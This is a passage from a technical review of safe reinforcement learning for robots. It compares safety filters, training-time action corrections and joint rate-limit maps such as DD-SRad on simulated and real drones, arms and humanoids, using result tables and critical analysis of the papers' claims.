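| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
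| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The policy trained with $\alpha=1$ scored highest with the filter, but its return collapsed to 31.2 without it. With $\alpha=10$, the average return did not depend on the filter. Every policy still violated the limits in tests without the filter, so a larger penalty reduces the performance lost by removing the filter but does not make removing it safe.

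Some violations still occurred during training with the filter because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the limits so that it would always find a solution. No violations occurred in tests with the filter. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but learning needed fewer steps. For example, the fastest filtered version reached 80% of its final return in one-seventh as many steps as the fastest unfiltered one.

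Penalising corrections also made the flight smoother. A policy that ignores the filter can repeatedly push against a limit and be stopped, which makes the controls oscillate. The measure of how much the controls changed fell from 16.4 to 7.5 with the filter and $\alpha=1$, and to 3.0 with $\alpha=100$.

For the real flights, the policies were trained in a randomised simulation and commanded only the drone's roll and pitch angles. The drone had to fly a two-metre figure of eight twice in 15 seconds while staying within 0.95 metres of the centre in each direction. Each policy flew five times with the filter on, and perfect tracking would have scored 375.

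| Training | Return on the real drone | Change in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 311.7 | 144 |
| Filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 314.2 | 235 |
| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 316.1 | 200 |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 305.5 | 154 |

Training with the filter raised the return by 20% over plain PPO, but by only 1.4% over PPO with a simple penalty for violations. PPO with the simple penalty also flew more smoothly than any of the filtered versions. The filter's advantage was clearer during training, when violations occurred on 6.3% of steps with the filter at $\alpha=1$, 14.3% with the simple penalty, and 47.7% with neither. The limits were therefore not hard during training, even in simulation.

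Markgraf and colleagues cite these flights as confirmation that proportional penalties work better than constant penalties or none. The flights do not support this claim, because every policy trained with the filter also had a proportional penalty. The simulations support part of it, since penalising corrections raised the return in simulation. The flights also do not show whether the constraint should be in the environment or in the policy, since no policy was trained with a gradient through the filter.

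### A correction that exists only in training

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses corrected actions to train the actor but never to control the robot. It addresses a limit on expected total cost, and the paper combines it with TD3 and SAC. It needs no model and no formula for the feasible set, only a cost critic $Q_c$ that learns to predict future costs.

For each state in an actor update, the method starts from the sampled action $u$ and tries 15 or 63 small random changes, along with no change at all. It picks the change $\Delta$ with the smallest value of

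$$0.1\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_1+\max\{0,\ Q_c(s,u+\Delta)-d\}$$

where $d$ is the cost budget. The corrected action therefore stays close to the original and has a lower predicted excess cost. If no candidate is sufficiently better, $\Delta$ is zero.

In the SAC version, the new part of the actor's loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(u\mid s)-\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s,u+\Delta)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,u+\Delta)+\mu\,\lVert\bar u-u\rVert_1\Big]$$

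where $\bar u$ is the corrected action $u+\Delta$, treated as a constant, and the algorithm adjusts the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ during training. The final loss averages this with the ordinary loss, in which the critics evaluate $u$ itself.

The critics and the entropy term therefore use different actions. If the knee policy samples a torque of 0.65 and the search finds 0.58, the critics evaluate 0.58, while the entropy term uses the log density at 0.65. If a safeguard executed the corrected torque, SAC would reward variety that the motor never produces. In SGPC, however, the motor receives 0.65, so the entropy term matches the robot's behaviour, while the critics evaluate a torque that the robot does not execute.

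The update also avoids the projection's derivative by taking the critics' gradients at the corrected action and passing them to the actor as though $\Delta$ were fixed. Gros and colleagues had shown that omitting this derivative generally biases the gradient for a projected policy. The last term pulls the actor's output towards the corrected action. Unlike the squared penalty's pull, this one does not weaken as the distance shrinks, but it disappears when the search returns zero.

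This pull seems to matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the SAC version, the return on a simulated walker with a speed limit dropped from 2831 to 861, and the average cost rose from 1.5 to 14.0. The complete method also did much better than SAC with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, which had a return of 921 and a cost of 27.1.

SGPC gives no hard guarantee. The robot executes the uncorrected action both during and after training, the search depends on a learned cost critic, and the limit applies only to the expected total. The tests allowed an average cost of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. On the four-legged Ant, the SAC version averaged 7.0, so the robot exceeded its speed limit on an average of seven steps per episode. On HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, the average cost was 0.0 over 500 test episodes, but the method does not rule out violations in other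 episodes.

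## 2026: Limits on how fast each robot joint may move

A motor cannot follow a command that jumps from one extreme to the other within a single control step. A rate limit therefore caps how much each joint's command may change:

$$|a_t^i-a_{t-1}^i|\le\delta^i \qquad\text{for every joint } i$$

Together with the ordinary range of each command, this limit makes the feasible set a box around the previous action. The box moves at every step, but it is never empty because the robot can always repeat its last command. In May 2026, Liao and colleagues published DD-SRad (Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing), a map into this box.

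### The previous action becomes part of the state

Suppose the knee motor has a rate limit of 0.2 and the actor proposes a torque of 0.9. The motor executes 0.7 if the last torque was 0.5, but −0.3 if it was −0.5. A critic that receives only the knee's angle, velocity and target gets the same input in both cases, so it can only learn an average of the two returns. The algorithm must therefore add the previous action to the state, $\tilde s_t=(s_t,a_{t-1})$, wherever it applies the constraint. Liao and colleagues prove that the next state then depends only on the current state and action, as reinforcement learning requires.

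The box can be tiny compared with the full range. On the four-legged Ant, where torques range from −1 to 1, Liao and colleagues limit four joints to 0.2 and the other four to 0.5, so the box covers at most $0.2^4\times0.5^4$, or one ten-thousandth, of the full range. If an untrained actor proposes absolute torques, clipping has to correct nearly all of them.

An actor can avoid this by outputting a change in the command instead of the command itself. In *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), an arm policy outputs a bounded increment for each joint, and the environment adds it to the current setpoint, which the policy observes. The bounds on the increments are the same at every step, so a hyperbolic tangent enforces the rate limit. Only the joints' position limits still need clipping.

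### The DD-SRad map

DD-SRad also works with changes, but it adjusts the permitted change near the ends of each joint's range:

$$a^i=a^i_{\text{prev}}+R^i\,\frac{u^i}{\sqrt{1+(u^i)^2}}, \qquad R^i=\begin{cases}\min(\delta^i,\ a^i_{\max}-a^i_{\text{prev}}) & \text{if } u^i>0\\[1ex] \min(\delta^i,\ a^i_{\text{prev}}-a^i_{\min}) & \text{if } u^i<0\end{cases}$$

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the change stays within the radius $R^i$. If the previous torque is 0.5 and the raw action is 1, the knee motor executes $0.5+0.2\times0.71=0.64$. If the previous torque is 0.95, the upward radius shrinks to 0.05 and the downward radius stays at 0.2.

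Each command depends only on its own raw action, so the derivative is a diagonal matrix with the entries

$$\frac{\partial a^i}{\partial u^i}=\frac{R^i}{\big(1+(u^i)^2\big)^{3/2}}$$

All entries are positive inside the range, so every component of the critic's gradient reaches the actor. At $u=5$ the map still passes on 0.75% of $R^i$, compared with 0.02% for a hyperbolic tangent.

The signal can still become very weak near the end of a joint's range. After a torque of 0.99, a positive raw action has a slope of at most 0.01, even if the critic assigns a clearly higher value to a lower torque. Liao and colleagues also claim that the ratio of the largest entry to the smallest never exceeds the ratio of the largest $\delta^i$ to the smallest, but this holds only in special cases such as $u=0$. With two equal limits and $u=(0,3)$, one entry is 32 times the other.

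They add $\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2$ to the actor's loss, with $\lambda=0.005$, to keep the raw actions where the slope is large. Unlike a penalty on corrections, this term also discourages permitted changes. On Ant with SAC, the joints used only about 20% of their limits when $\lambda$ was 1.

For SAC, the log-density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log\pi(a\mid\tilde s)=\log p(u\mid\tilde s)-\sum_i\Big[\log R^i-\tfrac32\log\big(1+(u^i)^2\big)\Big]$$

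A smaller radius raises the density, so SAC's entropy bonus is smaller near the ends of a joint's range. This favors policies that keep some room on both sides.

### A box and a ball

Liao and colleagues compare the box with a ball around the previous action. The ball's radius must equal the smallest limit, or the slowest joint could move too fast. For Ant, the volumes are

$$V_{\text{box}}=0.4^4\times1^4=0.0256, \qquad V_{\text{ball}}=\frac{\pi^4}{24}\times0.2^8\approx0.0000104$$

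The box has about 2,460 times the volume of the ball. A factor of 63 comes from the shape, since a ball leaves out the corners of a box, and a factor of 39 comes from the four faster joints. Volume exaggerates such differences in high dimensions. Making each side of an eight-dimensional box 2.65 times as long would also multiply its volume by about 2,460.

The ball also represents earlier work poorly. Liao and colleagues attribute it to Kasaura and colleagues, but radial squashing as published in 2023 scales each action by the distance to the boundary in that action's direction, so it can reach every point inside the box. The factor of 2,460 applies to the ball, which the 2023 benchmark did not use.

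One variant adds a projection after the ball. According to the list of settings, it uses the same radius, which would keep Ant's joints to at most 20% of their combined limits. The reported figure with SAC is 58%, so the listed radius cannot be right.

### Results on four simulated robots

The table shows average returns and standard deviations over five seeds under the tighter set of limits. The tanh version uses DD-SRad's radius and replaces only the squashing function.

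| Robot and algorithm | DD-SRad | Tanh version | Clip with penalty | Clip | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TD3 | 4260 ± 176 | 3484 ± 781 | 2917 ± 289 | 1998 ± 282 | 1246 ± 376 |
| Ant, SAC | 3112 ± 788 | 2719 ± 174 | 1998 ± 125 | 1517 ± 137 | 1448 ± 996 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 4329 ± 529 | 4000 ± 318 | 3641 ± 681 | 1484 ± 1042 | 1518 ± 185 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 4290 ± 682 | 4205 ± 231 | 3796 ± 59 | 1798 ± 246 | 1432 ± 147 |
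| Hopper, TD3 | 3312 ± 384 | 2712 ± 228 | 3256 ± 196 | 849 ± 251 | 2394 ± 322 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2610 ± 183 | 2334 ± 276 | 2319 ± 208 | 1278 ± 165 | 2195 ± 735 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5498 ± 203 | 5313 ± 341 | 5291 ± 119 | 4420 ± 117 | 2270 ± 1126 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5620 ± 215 | 4868 ± 267 | 5204 ± 176 | 5191 ± 346 | 2742 ± 1350 |

DD-SRad has the highest average in every row, and also in all eight settings with looser limits. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the size of the lead is uncertain because in seven of the eight rows, the gap to the runner-up does not exceed the larger of the two standard deviations. The comparison may also favour DD-SRad because Liao and colleagues tested different values of $\lambda$ for it on Ant, then gave the clip's penalty an equivalent weight.

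The paper states that DD-SRad matches or exceeds the return of an unconstrained policy, but reports no scores for one. On HalfCheetah, DD-SRad's return was lower under the tight limits than under the loose ones, by 28% with SAC and 35% with TD3.

The humanoid's "tight" limits of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are looser than its "wide" limit of 0.4 for 12 of its 17 joints, which may be why DD-SRad scored higher under the tight ones. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulated robot, its torques range from −0.4 to 0.4. If the experiments used these units, no change in torque could exceed 0.8, so the 0.8 limit had no effect on the six joints it applied to. Because the actions are torques, the limits apply to changes in torque, not to joint speed.

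The settings also list a hyperbolic tangent at the actor's output. If it applies to TD3's raw actions, they cannot exceed 1, and without exploration noise each joint can use at most 71% of its limit. TD3 then could not reach the whole box, contrary to the theorem.

### Clipping with and without a penalty

On Ant with TD3, clipping scored 1998 without a penalty and 2917 with one. Both versions apply the constraint in the environment, even though the penalised one is labelled "critic-aware", so the 919-point gap measures the effect of the penalty, not of where the constraint is applied.

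The larger gap between DD-SRad and clipping with a penalty does not show the effect of placement alone either, because DD-SRad moves the constraint into the policy, replaces the clip with a smooth map and uses a different penalty. The experiments do not include a clip inside the policy, which would separate these changes.

Liao and colleagues attribute the clip's lower scores to its derivative, which cuts off the gradient at the boundary. But when the critic is trained on raw actions, no gradient passes through the clip, so a flat critic is the more likely explanation.

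Their statements on violations contradict one another. They write that all constrained methods had none, then that plain clipping with SAC had some under the tight limits, without giving a number. For the humanoid simulations described below, they again report none for any constrained method. A correct clip always enforces the limit, so any violations must come from a programming error or from counting raw actions. (The column "CV" in their results is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, not a count of violations.)

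The paper also describes an optional backup that shortens the whole change if its length exceeds $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and reports that the backup acts less than 0.1% of the time. The paper's proof implies that only rounding errors should trigger it. DD-SRad's guarantee follows from the formula, so it does not depend on this measured rate.

### Two simulated humanoids

Liao and colleagues also trained simulated versions of two commercial humanoids, the Unitree H1 on rough ground and the G1 on flat ground. They calculated the limits from the manufacturer's top joint speeds. On the H1, the hips may change by up to 0.40 per step and the ankles by up to 0.18. They trained both robots with FastSAC, a version of SAC for thousands of parallel simulations.

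| Method | H1 return | H1 falls | G1 return | G1 falls | G1 speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-SRad | 37.1 | 48.7% | 5473 | 0.3% | 0.138 |
| Tanh version | 34.6 | 58.7% | 5145 | 2.2% | 0.207 |
| Clip with penalty | 23.1 | 70.2% | 5213 | 5.7% | 0.224 |
| Clip | 19.5 | 88.0% | 4954 | 0.0% | 0.139 |
| Ball | 0.8 | 100% | 1312 | 91.0% | 0.360 |

On the H1, DD-SRad performed clearly better than both clips, but its lead over the tanh version is within one standard deviation. On the G1, plain clipping followed the commanded speed as accurately as DD-SRad and never fell. Liao and colleagues attribute the penalised version's larger speed error to the clip, but plain clipping uses the same clip, so the penalty is a more plausible cause.

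DD-SRad needs a separate limit for each joint. Liao and colleagues leave limits that couple several joints to future work, and they did not test DD-SRad on a real robot.

### When a joint cannot stop at once

A rate limit on commands restricts only the next step. This is enough for the command, which can stop changing at any time, but a moving joint needs room to stop, like the cart that rolls towards a wall.

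Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, compute the range of accelerations from which the joint can still respect its limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The network's output $m$, between −1 and 1, selects a point in that range:

$$a_{t+1}=a_{\min}+\frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max}-a_{\min})$$

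The range never becomes empty, and the formula can be computed without a solver. Its slope does not shrink near the limits, and the actor can reach them exactly. DD-SRad's experiments don't include a linear map of this kind, so they don't show that a smooth squashing function is needed.

Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated seven-joint arm with PPO to move as fast as possible. Across 1,000 test runs at 240 decisions per second, it averaged 91% of its speed limit without a violation. With a penalty that grew near the limits, it averaged 51% and broke a limit in 8.0% of runs. With a reward of zero for each violation, it averaged 71% and broke a limit in 52.7% of runs. They also transferred a policy to a real robot. *TrueÆdapt* (2020) had earlier clipped the network's output to the valid range, and its policy for balancing a ball on a plate worked on a real arm.

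### Rate limits on real arms

On real arms, engineers often add the rate limit after training, downstream of the policy. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), a Franka arm's policy sets target positions 50 times per second, while a controller running 1,000 times per second limits the torques and how fast they change. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) adds a limit of 0.05 radians per step only when the policy runs on the real arm.

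Clipping each joint's change separately can alter the direction of a movement. If the requested changes for two joints are 0.10 and 0.02, clipping each to 0.05 gives (0.05, 0.02), which points in a different direction. *Prism-GRPO* keeps the direction by multiplying all the joints' changes by the same factor, giving (0.05, 0.01). *FreeSpeed* (2026), which presents a method for running robot policies faster, found that in simulation at double speed, 59.7% of actions exceeded the controller's original range and would have been clipped.

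A joint's actual position can differ from its commanded position, so limiting the command does not directly limit the joint. In *PolicyIK* (2026), an arm holding a position near the end of a joint's range needs a command slightly beyond that position to counter gravity. The hardware version therefore lets the command exceed the joint's bound by 2 degrees, but only while the measured angle is within the bound. The command can also be at most 0.25 radians ahead of the measured angle.

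*ActSafeGuard* includes per-joint rate limits in the training of large robot policies that imitate demonstrations. In a simulated shoe-placing task, success fell from 98% to 3% when training treated the safeguard's scaling factor as a constant, probably because the network kept lengthening movements that the safeguard then shortened again. A policy trained without the safeguard and clipped afterwards succeeded 90% of the time, so the fall to 3% is weaker evidence for sending the gradient through the constraint than it first appears. The real-robot tests used position limits and a corridor, but no rate limits.

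### Torque and speed limits on walking robots

A motor can produce less torque as it turns faster. *OmniXtreme* (2026) therefore clips a humanoid's torques to a speed-dependent limit inside the training simulator, which puts the constraint in the environment. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) trains a fast four-legged robot with a similar limit. In *Push the Limit* (2026), a full-size humanoid sprinted with its hip and knee motors at about 99% of their torque limits. Relaxing those limits in simulation made it faster, so the motors rather than the learning method limited its speed at that point.

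*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft method for a four-legged Unitree Go2. During PPO training, it treats each violation as a chance of up to 25% that the episode ends, which reduces the credit for that step and all later ones. In simulation, the policy broke its most frequently violated limit on 0.50% of steps, compared with 1.9% for reward penalties and 53.4% without limits. On the real robot, the rate was between 0.5% and 1.2%, depending on the course. Kordos and colleagues state that the method gives no formal guarantee.

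Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, show how such a policy can behave on another machine. They trained a walking policy for the H1 with the same termination method, then ran it on the real humanoid with and without a filter. The filter solves a quadratic program at each step and limits the acceleration of each joint as it nears its top speed:

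$$\ddot q\le\lambda\,(\dot q_{\max}-\dot q)$$

Here $\dot q$ is the joint's speed, $\ddot q$ its acceleration and $\lambda$ a positive constant. If the model's acceleration estimate is off by up to $\bar\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most $\bar\delta/\lambda$.

The table shows violations per second on the real H1. One filter stays close to the policy's torques, and the other stays close to the accelerations those torques would cause.

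| Limit | Policy alone | Filter on torques | Filter on accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |

On the real robot, both filters removed all torque violations, but the joints still broke their speed limits about once per second. In simulation, neither filter allowed any violation. The robot's mass differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kg, and even the corrected model was imperfect. Muraccioli and colleagues also suspect that the filter's estimate of outside forces lags when a foot hits the ground.

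The filter did not make the simulated robot walk worse. Under an aggressive speed command, the median time until a fall or a safety stop rose from 2.59 to 3.10 seconds with the torque version of the filter. Every run with the filter ended in a fall, whereas most runs without it ended because a joint exceeded its limits.
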